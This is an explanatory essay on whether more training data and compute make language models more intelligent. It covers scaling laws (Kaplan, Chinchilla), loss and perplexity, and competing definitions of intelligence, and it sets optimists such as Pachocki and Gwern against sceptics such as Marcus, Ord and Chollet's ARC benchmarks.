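# Does more training data make language models more intelligent? The debate over scaling and its limits

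## Data, compute and loss: what is being scaled and how it is measured

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Developers build one by feeding an enormous amount of text through a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Since about 2020, the models have improved roughly in step with increases in training text, network size and computing power.

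Researchers disagree about what follows from that. Some expect more scale to keep producing more capable models. Others accept the past gains but doubt that anyone can use them to predict future ones. Still others credit better methods and better-chosen text more than volume. Part of the disagreement is about words. "Scale" covers several different quantities, "better" can mean a lower prediction error or a higher exam score, and "intelligent" has two meanings that differ in how they treat the amount of training data.

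### Pretraining and loss

Pretraining, the first stage of training, uses most of the text. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, describes it as the stage in which a model gains knowledge of language and the world by repeatedly predicting tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020) used a list of 50,257 tokens to split a collection of 16 billion words into about 23 billion tokens, or 1.4 per word.

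The model receives a stretch of this text and gives every token on the list a probability of coming next. The training program then adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have given the actual next token a higher probability, and repeats the process. Lecture slides from Vassar (2025) call this self-supervised training because the text itself supplies the correct next token, so nobody has to label it.

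The error on a single token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. A textbook chapter published by Manning defines the cross-entropy loss as the average of these errors, and the perplexity as e raised to the power of the loss. For example, take the sentence "The dog chased its tail", treat each word as one token, and suppose that a model gives the four words after "The" probabilities of 0.10, 0.25, 0.50 and 0.80. The errors are 2.30, 1.39, 0.69 and 0.22. Their average, the loss, is 1.15, and the perplexity is about 3.2, which means the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among about three equally likely words.

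The loss would be 10.8 for a model that assigned equal probability to all 50,257 tokens, and zero for one that always assigned the correct token a probability of 1. No model can reach zero because text is partly unpredictable. The loss that even the best possible model would have is called the irreducible loss.

To find out whether a model has learned something general, researchers measure the loss on text that the model has not seen. Kaplan and colleagues held back 660 million tokens for this. The number they got depends on the text and on the token list, so a loss from one laboratory means little next to a loss from another. Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, made the same point in November 2026 when he published his company's losses, which it measures on its own internal code. (He reports "log-perplexity", which is another name for the loss.)

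Pretraining produces a model that continues text. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, which covers everything they do to the model after pretraining. They fine-tune it on smaller sets of chosen examples and apply reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards successful outputs, such as a correct proof or working code, instead of training the model to predict existing text. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work and is now chief science officer of the developer Anthropic, stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the pretraining loss does not depend on the RL stage.

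So a model can become much more useful while its pretraining loss stays the same. Pachocki's example is chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. This drastically raises capability but does not improve perplexity. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, the International AI Safety Report 2026 found that improvements increasingly centre on post-training.

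### Two scaling laws

Earlier researchers had already noticed that loss falls in a regular way as training grows. Kaplan and colleagues gave the regularity the form that the industry adopted. They trained transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. They varied model size, data and training compute (the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that training takes). Whenever the other two were plentiful enough not to get in the way, the loss followed a power law, meaning that each doubling of the quantity cut the loss by the same percentage:

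- for N parameters, the loss is proportional to N^−0.076, so doubling the model cuts it by 5%;
- for D tokens, it is proportional to D^−0.095, so doubling the text cuts it by about 6%;
- for C operations of compute, it is proportional to C^−0.050, so doubling the compute cuts it by a little over 3%.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes these small exponents as diminishing returns. Under the compute law, halving the loss takes about a million (2^20) times as much compute. People were impressed by how regular the trends were over more than six orders of magnitude. Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend at the upper end, though they added that the loss must flatten out somewhere before zero. They also found that data and model size have to grow together, because the gains shrink if one grows while the other stays fixed.

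A developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between training a larger model and training on more text. Kaplan and colleagues advised using most of any increase in compute to enlarge the model. With ten times the compute, they recommended a model about 5.5 times as large, trained on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers moved in that direction. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Two years later, a model from Microsoft and Nvidia had 530 billion parameters and was trained on slightly fewer tokens than GPT-3.

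Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that this was a mistake. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Each token requires about two operations per parameter in the forward pass and about four more in the backward pass, which computes how to adjust the parameters. With a fixed compute budget, a larger model must therefore train on fewer tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues trained models of many sizes at each of nine budgets, giving every model as many tokens as the budget allowed. At each budget, loss first fell and then rose as model size increased, because small models lacked capacity and large ones had seen too little text. As the budget grew, the best model size and the best token count grew at nearly the same rate, each with about the square root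 of compute.

From more than 400 training runs they then fitted one formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L(N, D) is the loss of a model with N parameters after training on D tokens.
- E is the irreducible loss.
- A/N^α is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size. A sets how large this shortfall is, and the exponent α sets how fast it shrinks as the model grows.
- B/D^β is the extra loss that comes from the limited number of training tokens, with B and β in the same roles.

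Hoffmann and colleagues reported E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a published chart, refitted the formula and got E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. The original constants were wrong because Hoffmann's team had rounded its exponents too coarsely and its fitting program had stopped early, which one of the lead authors confirmed. The original constants imply that the best ratio is about 70 tokens per parameter, while the corrected ones imply about 20.

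Hoffmann and colleagues also used a ratio of 20 tokens per parameter when they tested the theory. Their model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. They compared it with Gopher, an earlier model with four times the parameters, about a fifth of the training tokens and roughly the same training compute. The table uses the corrected constants to show where each model's loss came from. Its last column gives scores on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects.

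| Model | Tokens per parameter | Extra loss from limited size | Extra loss from limited text | Predicted loss | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | about 1 | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.00 | 60.0% |
| Chinchilla | 20 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 | 67.6% |

Gopher's shortfall came mostly from too little text. Loss on a fixed compute budget is lowest when α times the size term equals β times the text term, because at that point moving a little compute from parameters to tokens lowers the text term by exactly as much as it raises the size term. Training at this point is called compute-optimal, and Chinchilla was trained very close to it. Because α and β are nearly equal, the compute-optimal ratio is roughly 20 tokens per parameter across a wide range of budgets.

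The comparison is imperfect because Chinchilla also had a better optimiser (the procedure that applies the nudges), and Hoffmann and colleagues had only these two comparable runs at large scale. The ratio has stood up well. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the original parameter counts differed from the standard formula by up to 15%, and that three ways of counting each gave a ratio of about 20. But the rule only minimises loss for a given training budget. It leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards, so a company that expects heavy use has good reason to train a smaller model on far more text than the rule prescribes.

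Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference between their advice and that of Kaplan's team to a training schedule that Kaplan's team had kept fixed for all runs, which made short runs look worse than necessary. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced the difference to other choices. Kaplan's team had not counted the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into numbers, had worked mostly with small models, and had used a formula without an irreducible loss. All these choices still allowed a good fit to the models that Kaplan's team had trained, but they made its advice wrong for models hundreds of times larger.

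### Four things that "scaling" can mean

Both laws treat "data" as one number, and common talk about scaling is looser still. It helps to keep four changes apart.

| Change | Parameters | Tokens processed | Distinct text | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More unique text | same | up | up | up |
| More passes over the same text | same | up | same | up |
| Larger model | up | same | same | up |
| More compute, spent compute-optimally | up | up | up, while new text lasts | up |

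The D in the Chinchilla formula counts tokens processed, and Hoffmann and colleagues assumed that nearly all of them were new. Their scaling runs made less than one full pass over the available text. Chinchilla itself repeated some of its data. Over its 1.4 trillion training tokens, it went through Wikipedia 3.4 times and the main web collection 1.24 times, but covered only about an eighth of the computer code. The formula can't be used to determine whether a tenth pass over Wikipedia is worth as much as fresh text, because the runs behind it didn't test this.

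Compute is not a separate term in the formula. It equals 6 × N × D, so a developer can use more of it in pretraining only by adding parameters or tokens. Under the compute-optimal rule, parameters and tokens grow together, each by about 3.2 times for ten times the compute. A model with ten times the compute has therefore usually been trained on more text and is also larger. If it turns out better, the comparison alone doesn't show whether the extra text or the larger size was responsible. Comparing Chinchilla with Gopher is more informative because compute stayed level while text went up and size went down. Even there, Chinchilla's loss under the formula is within 0.16 of the floor, and extra text alone could remove less than half of that gap.

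### Two meanings of intelligence

People usually call a model more intelligent if it does more things and does them better, and AI researchers have mostly used the word the same way. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, opposed this view in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that we can infer little about a system's intelligence from its skill at a task unless we know how it acquired that skill, because developers with unlimited training data can "buy" as much skill as they like.

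Chollet's clearest example is chess. Nobody is born knowing the game, so a person who plays it well must have learned it using a general ability to learn. Skill at chess is therefore decent evidence of intelligence in people, but a program can play equally well without any such ability. For this reason, Chollet defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much new skill a system gains for a given amount of experience and built-in knowledge, on tasks it was not prepared for. He built the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of abstract visual puzzles, to test for it.

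The answer to the title question depends on which of these definitions we use. Suppose two models score the same on every exam, but one needed a thousand times less text. They are equally intelligent on the performance view, but on Chollet's view the one that needed less text is far ahead, and training the other on more text would not help it catch up. *The sample efficiency black hole*, a 2026 essay, estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens by adulthood, while a leading model is trained on tens to hundreds of trillions, at least fifty thousand times as many.

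Scale does improve learning efficiency in at least one narrow sense, though. Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models reach the same loss from fewer tokens, so adding parameters makes learning to predict text more efficient. Pachocki recalls that GPT-3 could also pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, with no further training. Chollet's definition has a weakness too. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on competing definitions of general AI, warns that a test built around one class of abstract puzzle may end up measuring only aptitude for those puzzles.

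On the performance side the problem is that single tests wear out. A test cannot separate two models that both score near zero, or two that both score near 100%. The research organisation Epoch AI gets around this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that it computes from many benchmarks, 41 of them by the count in Epoch AI's documentation. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, explain the method. They assume that each model has one number for its capability and that each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. In the simplest version the expected score is

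score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

which is an S-shaped curve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty gets half marks, and the slope sets how soon the test saturates. Because many models have taken several of the same tests, a statistical fit can place them all on one scale, even models that share no test. Epoch AI fixed the units so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The scale has no maximum.

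ECI measures intelligence only in the sense of performance, so a high score is not evidence that a model learned efficiently. A specialized model may score low overall while excelling in its field. Developers can also inflate scores by tuning models to particular benchmarks. Epoch AI acknowledges both problems. It runs some tests itself and collects scores from independent leaderboards, because developers may publish only their best results.

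### Three claims that need separate evidence

People who say that scaling works may mean that loss falls predictably with scale. This claim has the best support, from hundreds of controlled training runs and several independent re-analyses. It holds for one kind of text at a time, when the model is trained on most of that text only once. Even then, Hoffmann and colleagues noticed a slight curve in their trend, so projections from their smallest models differed from projections from their largest.

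People who say that scaling makes models more intelligent may mean that lower loss brings more capability. Chinchilla is evidence for this, since its loss was predicted to be only 0.03 lower than Gopher's, yet it scored 7.6 points higher on MMLU. It beat Gopher in 51 of the 57 subjects and did worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic. Pachocki holds that progress on loss is the main way new capabilities emerge. He also grants that perplexity does not correspond directly to any task people care about, and that it was not clear in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. The claim about capability is therefore much weaker than the claim about loss when it is applied to particular skills, which the fitted formulas do not cover.

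Or they may mean that the trend will continue. Whether it does depends on the supply of text and compute, and on the irreducible loss, which OpenAI says it does not know for its own data. The irreducible loss is hard to estimate. Two fits to largely the same runs from the Chinchilla experiments put it at 1.69 and 1.82, a difference almost as large as the gap between Chinchilla's loss and the irreducible loss in the better fit.

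## The case that scale keeps producing capability

People who expect scale to keep working usually begin by arguing that a program has to model some of what produced varied text to predict it well, because text records what people know, want and reason about. Being able to add makes it easier to predict the next line of a worked sum, and keeping track of what a character knows makes it easier to predict the character's reply. Training on prediction alone could therefore produce many skills that nobody programmed.

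### Prediction as compression

Pachocki's November 2026 essay for OpenAI describes a language model as a compressor of a very large body of text, which is mathematically equivalent to a predictor. A file compressor saves space by using short codes for likely content and long codes for unlikely content. The ideal code for a token with probability p is −log₂(p) bits long, so a token with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit and a token with a probability of 1/1,024 takes ten. The loss is the average code length, apart from the base of the logarithm. When the loss on unseen text falls, the model has learned a regularity that it was missing before.

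In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the pseudonymous essayist Gwern describes how learning the regularities in text improves prediction, measured in bits per character. Random guessing takes 8 bits. Knowing how often each letter and space occurs reduces this to about 5, and knowing which words exist reduces it to 3 or 4. At around 2 bits, generated sentences start to make sense, and somewhere between 1 and 2 the output sounds human for a few sentences at a time. People guessing the next character reach about 0.7.

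Gwern argues that most of what we call intelligence lies in the last small reductions in a model's prediction loss. Always choosing the right pronoun for a character called Janelle, instead of picking "he" or "she" at random, improves the loss by less than 0.02 bits per character. Remembering that a character died ten sentences ago improves it by ten-thousandths of a bit or less. The improvements get smaller as the abilities behind them get more demanding. Pachocki similarly expects small gains in perplexity near the irreducible loss to bring larger leaps in intelligence.

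The amount of text matters to the argument because a network can lower its loss by memorising answers as well as by learning a method. A network could store the answers to all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. It could not store the billion billion sums of two numbers below a billion, but the method of addition takes no more room than before. Gwern claims that with little text, memorising is the easier way to a low loss, so training finds it first. With enough text, and a network large enough to hold the method, he argues that training finds the method instead.

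The text also has to be varied. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made this point to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026). As Amodei remembers it, GPT-1 learned from about a billion words of fiction, and getting better at predicting fiction did not help it much with other tasks. OpenAI then trained GPT-2 on a broad scrape of the web, and abilities started to carry over. Given a list of houses with their floor areas and prices, the model could continue the pattern, a crude form of linear regression. This example supports using more varied data at least as much as it supports using more data.

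Gwern himself described a gap in this argument. It shows that a perfect predictor would have to understand the world, but not that a real network will get anywhere near perfect prediction. The necessary text might not exist, the network might be far too small, or its design might be unable to represent abstractions. Training might also keep lowering the loss by absorbing more facts without ever reaching the reasoning. Gwern says the argument had always felt to him like a magic trick, and that GPT-3 changed his mind.

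### What the early advocates predicted

Amodei says he wrote the idea down in 2017, in a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He argued in it that clever techniques matter little and that about seven things matter a lot: the amount of compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that can keep scaling, and two items related to numerical stability. He was not especially confident at the time. When he saw language models scale in 2019, he put the odds at about 50%.

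In the same year, the reinforcement learning researcher Rich Sutton made a similar argument in *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). Looking back over 70 years of AI research, he concluded that general methods that make use of computation win in the end, by a large margin. Most researchers work as if the available computation were fixed, in which case building in human knowledge is the best way to improve a system. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and over a period slightly longer than a typical project, the general method overtakes the hand-crafted one. His argument leaves open whether language models are among the methods that will win. Patel, who interviewed Sutton in 2025, reports that Sutton is sceptical of them. In Patel's paraphrase, a system that truly learned as humans do would not need billions of dollars of data and specially built practice environments to learn to use a spreadsheet.

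Gwern's bolder and more specific version, the "strong scaling hypothesis", is that once researchers have a network design that scales, they can train ever larger copies of it, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on so much varied data. He contrasted it with a weaker view, which he attributed to DeepMind, that researchers must first invent the right algorithms piece by piece and can then scale each one. He also forecast that, if the compute trend held, a successor to GPT-3 with a thousand times the compute would have a loss about 28% lower. He wrote that he did not know what such a model would be able to do, and that he knew of nobody who did.

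Gwern thought that models with trillions of parameters would be both possible and useful. He doubted that many organisations would change course, but he was wrong. In his follow-up of May 2022, he listed several that had built their own GPT-3s and wrote that "the curves have not bent". On the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov estimates in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* that the largest models of September 2026 have 10 to 20 trillion parameters, roughly ten times as many as a year earlier.

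*Larger Language Models May Disappoint You*, a sceptical essay from the GPT-3 era, set out the enthusiasts' argument in order to reject it. It predicted that bigger models would be useful but not "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not, and that they would achieve little in abstract reasoning.

### Pachocki's case and the mathematics results

Pachocki's essay is the fullest recent statement of the optimistic view. It divides AI development into building intelligence and eliciting it. A company builds the intelligence by pretraining a model on a very large computer, which gives the model latent capabilities that nobody can list in advance. Prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then draw out particular capabilities. Pachocki grants that algorithmic progress can blur the line between the two stages.

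Pachocki says the pretrained GPT-4 could already make productive use of chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through intermediate steps. OpenAI noticed this and trained for it deliberately, which produced the modern reasoning models. In his telling, the most important post-training advance of recent years started as a side effect of pretraining. Amodei, by contrast, thinks reinforcement learning (RL) scales in its own right. He says scores on mathematics contests and many other tasks rise by a steady amount each time the length of RL training is multiplied by a given factor. Both men expect more compute to bring more capability, but they would use it differently.

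Pachocki points to the gains across the GPT series. GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs, GPT-3 could learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4 could reason in steps. Models with a loss below 0.8 on OpenAI's internal code brought what he calls transformative capabilities in mathematics and cybersecurity. The step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 is the best evidence that scale itself produces capability. GPT-3 was 117 times larger, and Gwern stresses that it had an old, simple design and was trained only to predict the next word. Developers changed a great deal besides size in later generations, so it is harder to tell how much of the improvement came from scale.

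OpenAI had been evaluating its models on open problems in mathematics for more than a year. Pachocki says that once the company upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76, it began producing groundbreaking results. In autumn 2026, he says, former mathematicians on the staff watched answers to questions they had long thought about arrive one after another in a single Slack thread. These results are better evidence than exam scores, because a model can do well on an exam if the questions, or similar ones, were in its training text. Nobody had written down the answers to the open problems. The results are also strong evidence against the forecast that models would achieve little in abstract reasoning.

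It is less clear whether they count as evidence for lower loss. In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model had already helped find a counterexample to a conjecture in discrete geometry that Paul Erdős posed 80 years earlier. In an email that Gary Marcus published in *Checking the Math Behind OpenAI and Anthropic's Latest Headlines* (2026), the computer scientist Cal Newport pointed out that OpenAI had tuned this model for long chain-of-thought reasoning. Such reasoning leaves perplexity unchanged, so Pachocki would call the tuning elicitation and say that a weaker base model would have had less to elicit. That may well be right, but the essay describes an upgrade, which can change several things at once.

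Boaz Barak of OpenAI takes the argument a step further in a few lines that Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, quoted in a post of November 30, 2026. Barak argues that a lower loss means a better model, that clever ideas lower the loss, and that better models are better at having clever ideas. Pachocki thinks an avalanche of advances in pretraining, like the one in mathematics, is conceivable as soon as 2027. OpenAI attributes the steep fall in its losses during 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute. The 2026 version of the case is that lower loss brings capability, and more text is only one way to lower it.

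### Diminishing returns

One objection is that each addition of data helps less than the one before. The economist Scott Sumner made this argument in *The Importance of Diminishing Returns*, a November 2024 post on Econlib. He wrote that someone who has absorbed ten well-chosen economics books would probably not know even twice as much after reading a hundred more. He also cited a Bloomberg report that Orion, OpenAI's next large model, had fallen short of the company's hopes.

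Gwern replied in the comments that everyone in the field already knew returns had been diminishing from the start, at a rate predicted by the power laws developers used to plan their models. Only a result worse than the power law would be news, he argued, and his short note *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'* defines diminishing returns as such a result.

Under the version of the compute law behind his 2020 forecast, ten times the compute should cut a model's loss by about 10%, and a hundred times by about 20%. A model trained with ten times the compute whose loss falls by 10% has therefore matched the prediction, even if its users are unimpressed. If its loss falls by only 5%, something has gone wrong.

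Gwern considered several explanations for the rumours about Orion. The training run might have failed for technical reasons. The scale-up might have been only tenfold, whereas he put the gaps between GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 at about a hundredfold each. The model might be predicting text worse than the scaling law predicted. Or it might be predicting text as well as expected but doing no better on benchmarks, where earlier models had improved in close proportion to their loss. He could not tell from press reports which explanation was right, and he thought only some of them would be bad news for anyone hoping for rapid gains. He was also not persuaded that text had run out. Developers had reported training on a few million books, he wrote, while Google Books held closer to a few hundred million.

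This is a good reply about loss because it defines failure in advance. But outsiders need both the loss and the compute of each model to check it, and developers rarely publish the two together. Capability has no equivalent law, so a disappointing benchmark score can always be attributed to too small a scale-up.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, interpreted the same reports differently in a passage that Simon Willison (2024) reposted. Clark accepted that larger models were gaining less on hard benchmarks than their predecessors had, but he argued that scaling was continuing because OpenAI's o3 and similar models also use much more compute when they answer. They do, but this is a different claim about scaling. Compute used for answering does not change the pretraining loss, so o3 could not confirm a law about pretraining.

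### Unpredicted skills and unproven causes

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development whom Mowshowitz quotes, agrees with Pachocki on one point, that nobody predicted which skill would appear at which loss. Gwern had complained about this years earlier, in a comment quoted by a reader in a LessWrong discussion of *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* He wrote that nothing about a score of 0.80 bits per character on one standard test text explains why a model with that score should be useful when a model at 0.90 is largely useless. He imagined a forecaster who could extend the line on the graph as far as anyone liked but could not say at what point a model could hack computers, which skill would come next, or how much money the next hundredth of a bit would be worth.

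Gwern's explanation is that the smooth loss curve is an average over hundreds or thousands of separate skills, each of which arrives abruptly, though researchers dispute how abruptly. That would make the overall loss predictable even when the arrival of individual skills is not. Gwern acknowledged that "Trends happen, until they stop," and his explanation implies that a trend lasts only as long as new skills keep turning up.

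Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when losses reach 0.68 to 0.70 but says he does not know what they will be, which limits what can be predicted from the case for scaling. His forecast would fail if models at that level were no more capable than those at 0.76, but almost any new skill would confirm it.

Mowshowitz accepts Pachocki's account of the mathematics and thinks perplexity is worth tracking, but he questions whether lower loss causes greater capability. AI companies improve everything at the same time, so loss would fall as capability rose even if lower loss contributed little to the gains. In OpenAI's own figures, pretraining loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He concludes that nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, with the larger GPT-4.5 as the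 exception.

A defender can answer that OpenAI spent those years eliciting capability that GPT-4's pretraining had already built. That may be true, but the answer fits any evidence, because a defender can attribute gains to elicitation when loss is flat and to new capability built in pretraining when loss changes too.

In *At Fixed Perplexity, Open Weight Models Improve 52%* (2026), Vladimir Ivanov estimated how fast the scores of open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download, rose on the Epoch Capabilities Index when the perplexity of the underlying base model stayed the same. They rose 52% as fast as the scores of the best open-weight models, with a range of 35% to 75%, so about half of the progress did not need lower perplexity. The other half may have come from lower perplexity or from something that improved alongside it. Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies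 to closed models from OpenAI and its rivals.

A direct test would give identical post-training to several base models with different losses, then compare their results on the same open problems. Pachocki's essay reports no such comparison.

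## The case against extrapolating from scale

Most sceptics accept that loss falls as training grows. They object to forecasts based on this trend, above all the forecast that enough text and hardware will produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work. Some doubt that a lower loss implies new abilities. Others question what each further gain requires, or whether models can solve kinds of problems that their training text doesn't cover.

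### Loss is not ability

Scaling laws predict only a model's loss, but people who use the model want to know whether it can find the fault in a program or understand a contract. Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University and a persistent critic of the scaling strategy, made this argument in his March 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". Predicting words, he wrote, is not the deep comprehension that true AI would need. He added that scaling laws are only observations that might stop holding, as Moore's law about computer chips arguably had. Several leaders of the field ridiculed him. In February 2025, Marcus (2025) quoted Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*. Nadella had told an audience that the laws are only empirical and that some scepticism is healthy.

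Loss could keep falling after a model stops gaining abilities. If a model can do only the kinds of task that appear in its training text, more text adds new skills for a while, until the text covers nearly every kind of task that people write down. Further text would then improve the model's predictions a little, by adding facts and rare phrases, without adding skills.

A trend can end for reasons that its earlier data don't show. Processor clock speeds rose for decades, then levelled off in the 2000s, when manufacturers decided that faster clocks cost too much and that other parts of the computer were holding it back. Model developers might also stop scaling for commercial reasons, or run short of good text, which a later section examines.

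Advocates of scale concede much of this. Gwern and Pachocki both say that nobody predicted which skill would appear at which loss. But the argument only removes a reason for confidence. If no law connects loss with ability, we also have no law for predicting where ability stops, so a sceptic who relies on this argument has no better grounds for forecasting a plateau than an enthusiast has for forecasting AGI.

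### What equal gains cost

The philosopher Toby Ord accepts the scaling laws and objects to how people read them. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), he points out that the famous 2020 graphs have logarithmic axes, and that the compute axis covers many orders of magnitude while the loss axis covers about half of one. Turned around, the compute law gives the compute needed for a chosen loss:

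compute multiple = (old loss / new loss)^20

Loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.05, so the compute needed to reach a given loss grows as the 20th power of 1/loss (1/0.05 = 20). The corresponding exponent is about 11 for training text and about 13 for parameters. Ord gives the example of a fall in loss from 6 to 3. If that fall is split into equal steps, each step takes more compute than the last.

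| Fall in loss | Compute multiple for this step | Total multiple so far |
|---|---|---|
| 6 to 5 | 38 | 38 |
| 5 to 4 | 87 | about 3,300 |
| 4 to 3 | 315 | about 1 million |

Each row represents the same reduction in error. Ord said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that developers had already paid for one halving of the error, and that after a second "probably it's game over".

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result, but they do not change the exponent of the scaling curve. Ord cites Epoch AI's estimates that training compute grows about fourfold a year and that algorithmic progress cuts that requirement by a factor of about three a year. Together, these multiply effective compute by about 12 a year.

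Test scores also rise slowly as compute grows. OpenAI's chart for o1, its first reasoning model, shows accuracy on a hard school mathematics contest rising in a straight line, but only because the compute axis is logarithmic. Raising the score from roughly 20% to 80% takes about a hundred times more compute at answering time. The line for RL compute is half as steep, so the same gain would take about ten thousand times more RL compute.

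Ord's estimate that halving the loss takes a million times more compute depends on measuring the loss from zero. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, 1.82 of Chinchilla's loss of 1.97 is irreducible, so no amount of compute would halve the total. When a developer splits compute optimally between model size and training data, the reducible part falls as compute to the power −αβ/(α+β), which is about −0.18 with the corrected constants. Halving that part takes about 47 times the compute, which is expensive, but a large company could pay for it more than once. The estimate of the compute needed therefore changes by several orders of magnitude depending on whether ability follows the total loss or only the reducible part, and the formula can't be used to tell which.

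GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as the model before, and Ord regards the progress as impressive per year but poor per unit of resources. He suggests that advocates such as Amodei were impressed because there was so much room to spend more. Still, he does not conclude that scaling is a mistake. If it eventually led to a system that could do more than half of all human work, even an enormous bill might be a good deal. Financial returns might also rise much faster than technical measures of quality.

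One contribution to *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord* starts with a pessimistic calculation about a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. If people earn a constant hourly wage, a task twice as long is worth exactly twice as much, so doubling the horizon cannot justify more than doubling the cost. The contributor finds this simplification implausible. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a reply on LessWrong, gives a reason to agree. A $100,000 query might solve an open research problem on which a $100 query makes no progress. The reply leaves open whether this happens in practice. It partly does in mathematics, where a nearly complete proof is worth far less than a complete one.

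In *When will language models be good enough?*, the machine learning researcher Colin Raffel (2026) asks what users need rather than what developers can afford. He retells the story of the Boeing 747. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years when Boeing developed it in the 1960s, and the company's main hope was a supersonic airliner. Sixty years later airliners still look much like the 747, because halving the time of an Atlantic crossing was not worth the price and the noise. Raffel wonders whether language models will follow a similar pattern. He cites an estimate that training costs grow about fivefold a year, and leaked documents that put OpenAI's training costs at roughly $10 billion. At that rate, they would reach about $250 billion in two more years.

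Raffel's example of wasted ability comes from Simon Willison, who asked Anthropic's Fable model to fix a small flaw in a user interface. The model built its own system for running the app and taking screenshots, then changed two lines. Raffel thinks a weaker model with suitable tools would have done the job better. He also notes that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, so small models keep reaching the level that was good enough a year earlier.

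This argument about demand gives a reason to think that many customers will not pay for larger models, but not that those models will fail to gain abilities. It applies well to recipes and interface fixes but poorly to drug discovery or mathematics, where the buyer wants what no existing model can do.

### Training coverage and new problems

A model might also score well because its training text contained problems like those on the test. Chollet built his Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, to rule this out. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every task is unique and needs only basic concepts such as objects and symmetry. Two people who took the private test scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

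For years, scaling barely improved models' scores on ARC-AGI. In a comment that Willison (2024) reposted, Chollet noted that GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. OpenAI's pretraining compute had grown about seventyfold between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and exam scores had risen sharply. This is the sceptics' best evidence that more pretraining improves a model's knowledge much faster than its ability to handle novelty.

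Then in December 2024, OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. Chollet wrote that everyone would need to update their intuitions about AI. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public practice puzzles, but earlier models had found such puzzles hard even after training on text from across the web.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests, has since narrowed the argument. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), it accepts that reasoning models can adapt to new problems to some degree, while base models without reasoning still do poorly even on ARC-AGI-1. It holds that reasoning models can automate a field if the base model knows enough about the field and answers can be checked exactly. It argues that human reasoning does not depend on domain knowledge in this way.

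The ARC Prize Foundation suspects that later scores on its puzzles are partly due to training on similar ones. A developer can have a model write new puzzles, check the solutions with a program, train on the successful reasoning and repeat this millions of times. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's reasoning used the correct ARC colour code, in which 3 means green and 6 means magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor any colours.

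ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games whose rules and goals the player must discover without instructions. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. Human testers could solve all the games, but the best models scored below 1%.

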